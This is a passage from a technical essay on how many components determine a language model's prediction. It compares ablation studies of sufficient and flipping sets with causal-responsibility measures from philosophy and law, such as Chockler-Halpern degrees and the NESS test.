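Finding that a set of two components passes the test in a model of seven billion parameters does not rule out voting. The test removes the components that oppose the answer along with all the others, which makes it easier to pass. In the running example, a single component would produce the answer if all the others were removed.

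The sets are also sufficient at only one position. Earlier positions run normally, so an attention channel in the set can bring in results from the full computation there. The search checks at every step whether the network still predicts the known token, so it can find a small sufficient set but cannot predict the token in advance. The set sizes it returns are upper bounds, because it may have missed a smaller set. The search also fails on many predictions, including 28 of the 60 it tried on Qwen2.5 7B, and the small medians cover only the cases where it worked. A few of the failures across the models are predictions that the token embedding alone already produces, which Oskin excludes.

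Setting so much to zero does not fully explain the result. Oskin ran a simpler search that replaced the removed components' output with that of the fixed linear map mentioned above, and it found a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when using zeros. But he also reports that the sizes change severalfold under some other replacement values, while the removal results hardly change, so the thirteen deserve more trust than the eight.

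The most direct evidence of overdetermination in Oskin's paper comes from running the search twice on his own model, once from the usual starting point and once from a random one. When both runs succeeded, they often found different sets. About half of the pairs shared at least half of their members, but a fifth had no members in common. The search itself also found more than one sufficient set on half of the predictions where it succeeded. Oskin remarks that an overdetermined prediction should give this result. Two sets with no common member resemble the two rocks that hit the bottle together more than they resemble votes, because any two winning coalitions in the running example must overlap. The resemblance is imperfect because each set is sufficient alone only after the components that oppose it are removed.

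### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In arithmetic, researchers have identified what many of the weak components respond to. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four open models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from unrelated calculations to find the neurons that mattered. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for the arithmetic in the sixteen middle and late layers when the other neurons in those layers were set to their average activations.

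Of the selected neurons, 91 percent matched simple rules, called heuristics. One neuron, for example, becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a first operand of a certain size, or to whether a number is even. Each rule that applies to 226 − 68 adds a little to the logit of 158. The range neuron also raises the logits of 157 and 159, so it could not determine the answer alone.

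To test whether the model relied on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that implement one rule and measured accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, so most answers stayed correct without a whole group of neurons that probably supported them. This is partly because the remaining rules still gave the right number enough support, and partly because some neurons don't activate on prompts that fit their rule, so switching them off there has no effect. A more targeted test selected neurons from all the rules relevant to each prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

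Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, the wrong answers had more relevant neurons, not fewer as the researchers had expected, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct number was slightly smaller. This is consistent with a weighted vote, in which many weak supporters can lose to a few strong opponents.

The claim that 200 neurons per layer are enough rests on a score that divides the correct number's logit by the highest logit of any token. A reduced network can score close to 1 even when a wrong number has a slightly higher logit, so a high score does not show that the network gets the answer right.

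In a July 2026 follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same neurons when a calculation is written as a bare sum, Python code or a word problem. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that all three rankings shared. For addition and subtraction, roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer restored nearly the full score in the late layers. Scores for multiplication and division improved more gradually as the set grew. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number at random had little effect.

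They then took calculations that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. So the same group of neurons can support the right answer or fail to, depending on how active they are. The neurons' rules were less stable than the group itself, since on average only 31 percent of the shared neurons received exactly the same classification in all three formats. Naganna and colleagues intervened only on neurons in the later layers and left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the neurons are enough only for the last part of the calculation.

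### Factual recall and a model of cells

Before these counts, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda had already described answers as sums of weak contributions in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024). On prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found several separate mechanisms that add to the logit of the right answer, each of which may be too weak alone. Some heads promote facts about the Colosseum and others promote countries in general, and "Italy" gets the highest logit because both groups support it. This additive pattern meets half of the definition of voting-style overdetermination, since each contribution can be insufficient. It does not establish the other half, which is that the total support exceeds what the answer needs. If the answer needs both kinds of support, there may be no surplus.

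Researchers have also run joint ablations outside language, on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The effects were subadditive, meaning that removing several features together had a smaller effect than the sum of removing each separately. This suggests that the features lie along the same path, so that removing one already breaks much of what the others would have affected. Redundancy from backups or surplus votes produces the opposite pattern, in which removals that do nothing singly change the answer together. Geneformer therefore shows overlap between features outside language, but it is not an example of voting.

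### Where the counts really differ

The small and large counts are much closer when they count the same kind of component. Oskin counts channels, while Gao and Gao count heads. When Oskin treats each head as one component, his net count for the GPT-2-sized model falls from 53 to 24. Gao and Gao needed 46 heads to account for 80 percent of the direct change in their margin. The tasks and models differ too much for a close comparison, but both counts are in the dozens, and neither supports the view that one head determines the output or that tens of thousands of components matter equally.

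The number of components also depends on the type of prediction. Oskin found that more confident predictions rest on fewer components, and he measured only predictions with a probability of at least 0.3. Labelling sentences with words unrelated to their meaning is harder for models of this size, with margins of around one nat, so it probably draws on more heads than a typical prediction does.

Counts for a whole task are larger than counts for one answer. In arithmetic, the 200 neurons per layer add up to 3,200 for each operation, but they have to cover every prompt, and different prompts use different rules. In Oskin's models, 79 to 100 percent of the components in the small sufficient sets appeared in the set for only one prediction. Combining the sets from many predictions would give a long list even if each prediction needed only a few components.

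A count also grows if it includes the components that feed into the direct contributors. When Oskin traced these in his own model, the median total rose from 53 to 736, or 1.6 percent of all components. Across the twelve outside models, the median ranged from 700 to 11,114. Counting only direct contributors leaves out components that can be responsible for the answer without writing to it directly.

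The thirteen is the closest counterpart among these figures to the 40 in the running example, because both measure how much support must be removed to change the output while the opposition stays in place. In the median case where this measure exists, the GPT-2-sized model kept its answer after losing its twelve strongest direct contributors and changed it after losing the thirteenth. Removing a different set of components might change the answer sooner, particularly if the set included early components with large indirect effects.

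## Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

No single vote was necessary in either a 7–4 or an 11–0 election, but each remaining supporter's vote would have become necessary after one changed vote in the first and five in the second. Chockler and Halpern use this number of changes to give each cause a score between 0 and 1. They base the score on a definition of actual cause that Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001.

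### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

For a causal model $M$ in a context $u$, the notation $(M,u)\models\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true, and $[X\leftarrow x']\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would be true if an intervention set $X$ to $x'$. Chockler and Halpern define $X=x$ as a cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: $(M,u)\models (X=x)\wedge\varphi$. The cause and the effect both actually happened.
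- AC2: One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, $Z$ (which includes $X$) and $B$, and find values $x'$ and $b'$ such that
  - (a) $(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\,B\leftarrow b']\,\neg\varphi$, and
  - (b) $(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x,\,B\leftarrow b',\,Z'\leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi$ for every subset $Z'$ of $Z$, where $z^*$ stands for the actual values.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

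The setting $b'$ is the contingency, a hypothetical change to other variables. AC2(a) requires the effect to depend on $X$ under that contingency. AC2(b) requires the effect to still occur under the contingency if $X$ keeps its actual value.

In the 11–0 election, let $X$ be the first vote and $\varphi$ the victory, and let the contingency be that voters 2 to 6 back the opponent. The original winner then leads 6–5. Changing the first vote reverses the result, which satisfies AC2(a), and changing it back restores the victory, which satisfies AC2(b). The first vote is therefore a cause of the victory, and the same argument applies to each of the other votes.

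AC2(b) keeps the test from counting too many events as causes. Billy's late throw passes AC2(a) because it becomes decisive if Suzy does not throw, but it fails AC2(b) because the bottle does not break if his "hits" variable stays at 0. Votes do not block one another, so AC2(b) excludes none of the winner's supporters.

Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005 after a counterexample. The effect must now also hold when only part of the contingency is in place. This makes no difference to a simple majority vote, since undoing some of the hypothetical defections only increases the winner's margin. It does matter in other cases, since a cause is always a single variable under the 2001 version but not under the 2005 version, as Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*.

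### From cause to degree

The degree of responsibility is 0 if $X=x$ is not a cause. Otherwise it is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change to make $X$ pivotal.

For equal votes, $k$ follows from the quota. Suppose $s$ components support the output and $q$ of them are enough. A given supporter is pivotal when exactly $q-1$ others support the output alongside it. It starts with $s-1$ others, so $(s-1)-(q-1)=s-q$ of them have to go, and each supporter's degree is

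$$\frac{1}{s-q+1}.$$

| Case | Supporters $s$ | Quota $q$ | Changes $k$ | Degree of each | Sum of degrees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Election won 6–5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Election won 11–0 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| Election won 1001–0 | 1001 | 501 | 500 | 1/501 | 2.00 |
| Ten sure shots at one prisoner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Running example | 200 | 161 | 39 | 1/40 | 5 |

The denominator, $s-q+1$, is the smallest number of components whose removal undoes the output. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance. If every component that matters has a degree of 1/3, the system can still work after losing any two of them at once.

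The last column shows that the degrees do not divide up a fixed amount of credit. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, count this as an advantage, because several people can be fully responsible for one outcome, and courts do not shorten a murderer's sentence because he had accomplices. In their example, three police marksmen shot a barrister during a siege in London, and each of the three wounds could have killed him. Each marksman has a degree of 1/3. The barrister has a degree of 1, because in their model the police would not have fired if he had not aimed a shotgun at them. But the point about accomplices also counts against giving each marksman only 1/3. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law sometimes rejects the idea that one wrongdoer's responsibility shrinks because another also caused the injury.

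A bigger limitation for networks is that the degree depends only on the surplus, so it measures how far a component was from being necessary but not how far it was from being sufficient. In a firing squad of forty sure shots, each soldier has a degree of 1/40, the same as a component in the running example. Yet each soldier could have killed the prisoner alone, while each component supplies 0.05 of the 8 nats that the answer has to overcome.

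### What counts as a change

The derivation assumes that each variable has two values, such as a vote for or against. But activations are continuous, and AC2(a) allows any alternative value within a variable's range. If a component can take an activation in that range that contributes −1.95 nats instead of 0.05, changing that component alone reduces the margin from 2 to 0. Then $k$ is 0 and the component's degree is 1. The degree is 1/40 only if the model gives each component two possible values, its actual activation and one that contributes nothing.

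The degree of responsibility depends on which activations are used as replacements. Suppose they come from an opposite prompt, on which each component contributes −0.05 nats. Each replacement then reduces support for the answer by 0.1 nats, so twenty are enough to change the answer, and every component's degree doubles to 1/20. Lagnado and colleagues raise a similar question about games with scores. If a player misses a target by five points, one can count the correction as one change or as several, and the other players' responsibility depends on that choice.

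When voters have more than two options, even a vote against the winner can count as a cause of the win. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) discusses an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, in which candidate A beats B and C by 17–2–0. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the two votes for B are causes of A's victory because they could have gone to C. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would lead C by 9–8, and one of B's voters could then have forced a tie by also switching to C. That voter's degree of responsibility for A's victory is 1/9, just below the 1/8 of someone who voted for A. In the same way, a network component that opposed an answer but could have opposed it more strongly would get credit for the answer. Restricting each component to two values, its actual contribution and zero for ablation, prevents this.

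### Unequal contributions

When contributions differ, counting supporters is no longer enough. Let $m$ be the margin and $c_i$ the contribution of the component in question. If contributions add up, $k$ is the size of the smallest set $K$ of other components for which

$$0 < m-\sum_{j\in K}c_j \le c_i.$$

The set must bring the margin within reach of component $i$ without undoing the answer itself.

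Suppose one component contributes 1.5 nats and 170 others contribute 0.05 each, against an opposition of 8. The margin is again 2. We can make the large component pivotal by removing ten small ones, which leaves a margin of 1.5, so its degree is 1/11. Making a small component pivotal also takes ten removals, the large one and nine small ones, which leaves a margin of 0.05, so its degree is 1/11 too. The large component contributes thirty times as much as the small one but gets the same score, because both belong to the same smallest group whose removal undoes the answer.

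A weak supporter can also have a degree of responsibility of 0. In the earlier case of one component contributing 9 nats and twenty contributing 0.05 each, no contingency makes a small component pivotal, because removing the other nineteen still leaves a margin of 1.05. All twenty therefore have a degree of 0, although together they supplied half of the margin.

### The cost of computing it

Finding $K$ is manageable when contributions add and the analyst rounds them to, say, a thousandth of a nat, because a computer can then build a table of the fewest components needed to reach each possible total. It is difficult when removing one component changes what others contribute, as often happens in real networks.

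Chockler and Halpern analyse the worst case, in which the equations can take any form. Their algorithm finds the degree through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is at least 1/20. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. About eight would do for 200 components, but each question can be very hard. When every variable has two values, each question is in NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed contingency, but no known method always finds one quickly. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, a companion paper, proves that computing the degree in these models is $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log n]}$-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that such a series of questions can solve. With more than two values per variable, it is $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^P[\log n]}$-complete.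 The questions are then harder, because even checking a proposed contingency can take a long search.

These results apply to the 2001 definition of cause. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) finds that two-valued models are no easier than general ones under the 2005 revision.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, calls the full computation intractable for all but very small systems. She proposes looking only for causes whose responsibility exceeds some threshold, which limits how many simultaneous changes must be tested. This suits engineers who check hardware designs and want the few most influential causes of a result. It does not suit voting, because a search with a threshold of 1/5 would test changes to at most four other components and would find none of the 200.

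Chockler and colleagues have applied the idea to machine learning in ReX, a tool that explains the labels an image classifier assigns. ReX masks parts of an image in different combinations and ranks the parts by their approximate responsibility for the label. It ranks only regions of the input, not neurons or attention heads inside the classifier.

### Joint causes and Parfit's smallest group

The definition that Halpern applied to Suzy and Billy in 2015 is a modified version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, with a new AC2:

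$$\text{AC2}(a^m):\quad (M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\,B\leftarrow b]\,\neg\varphi,\quad\text{where } b \text{ is the actual value of } B.$$

Clause (b) is no longer necessary, because holding variables at their actual values cannot undo the effect.

No single vote in the 11–0 election is then a cause, only sets of six, of which there are 462. The joint causes in the running example are the sets of 40 components, and their number is

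$$\binom{200}{40}\approx 2\times10^{42}.$$

Halpern suggests that when people talk about causes, they often mean the parts of a joint cause. He also proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is itself a cause under both older versions. So for equal votes, the definitions identify the same components and differ only in whether each one is called a cause or part of a cause. The degree of responsibility also carries over, as one divided by the number of components in the joint cause.

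The definitions differ more when there are three candidates. *What caused what?* (2017) considers a vote of 13–2–0 and concludes that, under the modified definition, the cause of A's victory should be any six of A's voters. The older definitions would also count the two votes for B, but the modified definition does not include them in any cause.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had proposed something close to a joint cause in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), for a moral purpose. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully claim that his own act made no difference. Parfit replies that they harmed the victim together. He defines the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group such that the harm would not have occurred if they had all acted differently. Requiring the smallest group excludes bystanders, as AC3 does in Halpern's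 definition.

There is only one such group with two shooters, but there are 462 with eleven unanimous voters, and Parfit's test gives no reason to favour any one of them. The test can show that a component belonged to some group that made the difference. This is true of all 200 components in the running example, each of which belongs to exactly a fifth of the groups.

### Blame as expected responsibility

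The degree of responsibility assumes full knowledge of what happened and how the system works. Chockler and Halpern define a second quantity, the degree of blame, for an agent who lacks that knowledge. The agent considers several situations possible before acting, each with a probability, and blame is the average degree of responsibility over them:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_{(M,u)}\Pr(M,u)\times\text{responsibility in }(M,u).$$

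Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman considers all ten rifles equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which reflects ignorance about which single marksman caused the death. If all ten fired live bullets and were sure to hit, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/10 because the death would be overdetermined.

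A network component has no beliefs, but the same formula can average its degree of responsibility over a distribution of prompts. Suppose a component always contributes 0.05 nats. On nine prompts out of ten, the answer resembles the running example and the component's degree is 1/40. On the tenth, the answer leads by less than 0.05 nats, so the degree is 1. The average is about 0.12, and more than four fifths of it comes from the tenth prompt. A component with a degree of about 1/8 on every prompt would have about the same average, so we can't tell from the average alone whether a component's outputs are usually overdetermined.

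### Do people's judgements follow the measure?

Psychologists have tested whether the degree of responsibility describes how people assign credit and blame. Lagnado and colleagues review an experiment in which teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a figure. Under one rule, the team won if at least one member was exactly right. When several members were right, participants gave each of them less credit the more changes it would have taken to make that member pivotal. The degree of responsibility predicted these ratings better than the but-for test.

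In their own experiment, 40 people rated how responsible one player was for a team's result on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". With the structure of the task held constant, the average rating was 48 out of 100 when two changes were needed to make the player pivotal and 58 when one was needed. It was 82 and 90 in two situations where the player was already pivotal. Ratings fell as more changes were needed, as predicted, but less steeply than the predicted drop from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3.

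Other comparisons contradicted the measure. When everyone on a team failed, participants held the players more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if one success would have been enough, even though each player was pivotal, with a degree of 1, only in the second case. Lagnado and colleagues explain the difference with criticality, meaning how much the team depended on a player before anyone acted. Over all the situations, the degree of responsibility alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and adding a simple rule for criticality raised it to 0.90. The but-for test combined with the same rule reached 0.89, so the overall fit is weak evidence for the 1/(k+1) formula in particular. The better evidence is that participants held non-pivotal players responsible, which the but-for test cannot explain.

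Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, studied how people assign responsibility for election results. They showed 208 people a total of 170 votes in committees of three or five, varying the quota, the members' parties and how each member voted. Participants rated the responsibility of members whose vote matched the outcome. Ratings rose as voters came closer to being pivotal, but they also rose when a vote was unexpected because it went against the voter's party or most of the committee. In the fullest statistical model, which explained 62 percent of the variation in ratings, raising a voter's degree of responsibility from 1/5 to 1 added about 12 points out of 100. Being the only one of five members to vote a certain way, rather than part of a unanimous committee, added about 22.

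These experiments support a graded notion of responsibility, but participants judged only cases where at most four changes would make a person pivotal, whereas the running example needs 39. People may also use responsibility to assess character and discourage bad conduct, as the effect of unexpected votes suggests, but these purposes don't apply to an attention head.

The degree of responsibility ignores how many ways a component can become pivotal, and one result suggests this is a fault that matters for networks. In an earlier team game that Lagnado and colleagues describe, the team won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded, and all four failed. Making A pivotal takes two changes, to C and D, and making C pivotal also takes two, to D and either A or B. Both therefore have a degree of 1/3, but participants blamed C more. A revised measure matched their judgements by counting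 the ways each player could become pivotal, which were two for C and one for A.

The degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest contingency, not on how many contingencies have that size. In the running example, each component becomes pivotal after the removal of any 39 of the other 199, and there are about $4\times10^{41}$ such sets. A component that became pivotal only after the removal of one particular set of 39 would also get 1/40, although removing 39 at random would almost never make it pivotal. Power indices would distinguish the two cases because they average over the possible coalitions.

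## The NESS test and minimal sufficient sets

The NESS test, from the philosophy of law, credits a component in the running example without supposing that any of the others behaved differently, whereas the degree of responsibility credits it only under the supposition that 39 others are gone. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, an event is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré introduced the idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright developed it from 1985 onwards. Wright coined the name in 1988, according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021).

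Lawyers wanted such a test because the but-for test fails when, for example, lightning and an arsonist each start a forest fire. The set containing only the lightning is sufficient for the fire, and removing the lightning leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, so the lightning is a cause. The arsonist's match is a cause for the same reason. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, claims that academics generally accept this analysis and that courts that know of it increasingly do, though he is describing the reception of his own theory.

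In 1965, the philosopher J.L. Mackie proposed a very similar idea, the INUS condition, which is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. A vote in an 11–0 election fits this description. It cannot win the election alone, but it is a necessary part of a group of six votes that can, and the candidate did not need that particular group. The two ideas differ when a cause is sufficient alone, as the lightning is. NESS includes such a cause, while Mackie's "insufficient", taken literally, excludes it. Wright also requires the sufficiency to run from cause to effect through a causal law, so mere deducibility is not enough. An analyst can often deduce from a late neuron's activation that an earlier head was active, but the neuron did not cause the head's activity.

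### Votes as they were cast

In the 11–0 election, any six votes settle the result, whatever the other five voters do. Five votes don't settle it, because the other six could go to the opponent. Each vote in a group of six is therefore necessary for that group to be sufficient. Each of the eleven votes belongs to 252 such groups, so each is a cause of the victory.

Chockler and Halpern reach the same result by supposing that five voters defected. The NESS test keeps all eleven votes as they were cast, and the analyst leaves five of them out of the set. The test still involves alternatives, because a set is sufficient only if it guarantees the outcome whatever the votes outside it are, but nobody has to work out what would have happened in a particular altered election. Wright calls necessity within a sufficient set "weak necessity" and reserves "strong necessity" for the but-for test.

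The NESS test also avoids the odd result in the 17–2–0 election, where the Halpern-Pearl definition made the two votes for B causes of A's victory. Any ten votes for A are sufficient for A to win. If a set has fewer than ten, all the votes outside it could go to B, and B would win. Adding a vote for B never helps make a set sufficient for A's victory, so the votes for B are not causes.

### Halpern's objection

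The test depends on the meaning of "sufficient", which Wright did not formally define. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses one of Wright's own examples to show the problem. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. David's shot caused her death, yet the poisoning also seems to pass the test, because the poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for death and the drinking alone does not.

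Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this fact matters but doesn't see how it helps. If Claire poisoned the tea and Pamela drank it, then Pamela dies whether or not she was alive when the poison took effect, so adding the condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient. The set might also need the conditions that Pamela isn't immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote in time. Without a definition of sufficiency, there is no principled way to decide when to stop adding conditions.

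The NESS test also has difficulty with partial contributions, because its result can depend on which alternatives were available. Suppose one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only discharge everything or nothing, its 15 units are sufficient, and the other's 13 are not a necessary part of any sufficient set. If it could have discharged any amount, Halpern argues, we can build a sufficient set that counts only 4 of its units, and the 13 are necessary to that set. The result under Halpern's 2015 definition also depends on the available alternatives, as the poisoning by Jane and Julie showed.

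In 2008, Halpern tried to repair the test with structural equations. He called a set strongly sufficient if it stays sufficient when we add any other facts that actually held. The poisoning fails this requirement once the model has a variable for death by poison, because that variable's actual value is 0. But he also required the set to be sufficient in every context, which he conceded was probably too strong. Under that requirement, if bad weather could have cancelled an election, no vote caused the victory, even on a sunny day. In a network the context is the prompt, and few sets of components would produce "Rome" on every prompt. Halpern proposed requiring sufficiency only over a chosen range of contexts instead.

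### Direct and chained causes

A fuller formalization comes from Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. He treats each structural equation as a bundle of Wright's causal laws. The event $C=c$ *directly* NESS-causes $E=e$ if there are other variables $W$ with values $w$ such that

- $C=c$ and $W=w$ both actually hold,
- together they are sufficient for $E=e$, meaning that the equation for $E$ gives $e$ whatever values all the remaining variables take, and
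- $W=w$ alone is not sufficient.

An event is a NESS cause, whether direct or indirect, if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the effect. In the poisoned tea example, only the shot or the poison taking effect could directly cause the death. The poison never took effect, so no chain leads from the poisoning to the death, and the poisoning is not a NESS cause of it.

Beckers also discusses a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if he loses his nerve. If the trainee shoots, his shot is a direct cause of the victim's death even though the victim would have died anyway, because the shot is sufficient for the death and the empty set is not. If he loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots, her shot is a cause. Halpern's 2008 version wrongly does not count her shot as a cause, even though the victim would have lived without it.

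Chains also create a problem. Suzy's not throwing lets Billy's rock hit the bottle, so a chain leads from her not throwing to the bottle breaking. Beckers finds this unacceptable, so he also requires that some alternative value of the cause would not have led to the effect along the same path or part of it. Suzy's throwing would have broken the bottle along part of that path, so her not throwing no longer counts as a cause.

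In a network, a component is a direct cause when its own contribution to the margin belongs to a sufficient set, and a chained cause when it works through later components. If the links in a chain are exact activations, almost every component that feeds a neuron is a direct cause of that neuron's activation, because it affects the exact value. Tracing the chains back a few layers then makes nearly every component in the network a cause of the answer. To be selective, the test needs links that are coarser events, such as "this head added at least 0.05 nats".

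### What the omitted components do

Beckers's condition that a set be sufficient "whatever values all the remaining variables take" works for votes, which have two values. A neuron can take a wide range of activations, and if the 39 components outside a set of 161 could each subtract several nats, the 161 would not guarantee the output. Whether a set is sufficient depends on which values the omitted components are allowed to take.

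Hadad, Katz and Bassan come closest to Beckers's requirement in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays close to the full network's for every combination of activations that the omitted components can take over a continuous range of inputs. They used verification software to prove this for circuits in image classifiers, and found that tiny perturbations broke circuits that had been checked only on sampled inputs. Most researchers instead choose one replacement value for each omitted component. In the voting analogy, zero ablation makes these components abstain, mean ablation makes them vote as they usually do, and resampling makes them vote as they did on another input.

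In the running example, suppose each of the 200 supporters contributes 0.03 nats on an average prompt and −0.05 nats on an opposite prompt, while the opposition stays at 8 nats unless the experimenter removes it.

| What the omitted components do | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest removal that undoes the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supporters contribute 0 | 161 | 40 |
| Supporters contribute their average, 0.03 | 101 | 100 |
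| Supporters contribute −0.05, as on the opposite prompt | 181 | 20 |
| Supporters and opponents all contribute 0 | 1 | 200 |

If the supporters contributed 0.05 on every prompt, mean ablation would change nothing. The empty set would then be sufficient, and no component would be a cause of this answer under mean ablation.

The bottom row matters most for reading published results. Oskin's eight-component sets are sufficient only in this sense, with the opponents silenced and the quota lowered. They are not NESS-sufficient sets for the original output, because the test allows only conditions that actually held, and the opponents were active. To measure how much support the answer needed against its opponents, the experimenter has to leave them active.

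### Sufficient sets and flipping sets

A minimal sufficient set is a group of components that is enough to guarantee the output, and no smaller part of it is enough. A minimal flipping set is a group for which removing or replacing all its members changes the output, and doing this to any smaller part does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for circuits, the sets of either kind determine the sets of the other as long as support is monotone, meaning that adding a component to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

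The argument is short. Let $F$ be a set of supporters that we remove.

1. If $F$ shares no member with some minimal sufficient set $S$, all of $S$ remains. By monotonicity everything that remains is sufficient, and the answer stands.
2. If $F$ shares a member with every minimal sufficient set, no such set remains whole. Any sufficient set contains a minimal one, so what remains is not sufficient and the answer falls.

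Removing a set of components flips the answer exactly when the set contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. Such a set is called a hitting set. The minimal flipping sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa.

In the running example, removing 39 components leaves 161, which is still a sufficient set. Removing 40 leaves only 160, so every set of 161 has lost at least one member. There are about $5\times10^{41}$ minimal sufficient sets, and the minimal flipping sets are the $2\times10^{42}$ joint causes already counted. Hadad and colleagues use the relation to search for circuits by finding small flipping sets and then the smallest set containing at least one member of each. This saves work when there are few small flipping sets, but not when there are as many as in this example.

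The relation also implies that, for votes of this kind, the direct NESS test and Halpern's 2015 definition pick out the same components when support is monotone and the replacement values are the same. A component passes the direct NESS test if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, and it is part of a cause under Halpern's definition if it belongs to some minimal flipping set. Under these conditions, every component that belongs to one kind of set also belongs to a set of the other kind.

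Support is not always monotone. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network in which one node computes the right output, and two others each carry the same irrelevant signal. The output node combines its inputs with XOR, which cancels identical pairs. The useful node is sufficient alone, but adding one of the other two spoils the output, and adding both restores it. Oskin found a similar effect in language models, where removing more components sometimes brought back a token that a smaller removal had changed. For such outputs, an experimenter cannot derive the flipping sets directly from the sufficient sets.

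### Which of the twelve neurons are needed

Researchers can list sets like these in full when the group is small enough. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI startup, argued in an essay that most neurons in language models are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worried that a neuron with a clear meaning of its own could do something quite different in combination with others. Goodfire demonstrated one such combination in the model Qwen3-32B, which answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

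The demonstration showed that the group of 18 neurons mattered, but not how many of them were necessary or whether a different group would have worked as well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, by Ömer Tekin Yavuz (November 2026), addresses these questions. His hardware didn't have enough memory to run the 32-billion-parameter model, so he looked for the same kind of effect in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. He used groups of 12 neurons, which have only $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, and measured every subset.

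Yavuz's questions take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must get from the film to Simba, whom he calls the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, he copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". He counted a flip when the bridge's logit overtook the answer's.

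| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping set, *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping set, range over questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Intervening on twelve selected neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases, while intervening on twelve random neurons never did. In 8 of the 28 cases, a single selected neuron was enough, so that neuron was pivotal for the original answer. In the other 20, no single selected neuron could change the answer but several together could, as one would expect of votes.

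The flips partly reflect damage to the original answer. Copying activations from a different two-step question, which contained no information about the right bridge, still removed a median of 85 to 92 percent of the margin. But the neurons were tied to their own question. Rephrasing it hardly changed the ranking of subsets by effect, and on the other questions the same neurons moved the margin by only 9 to 18 percent.

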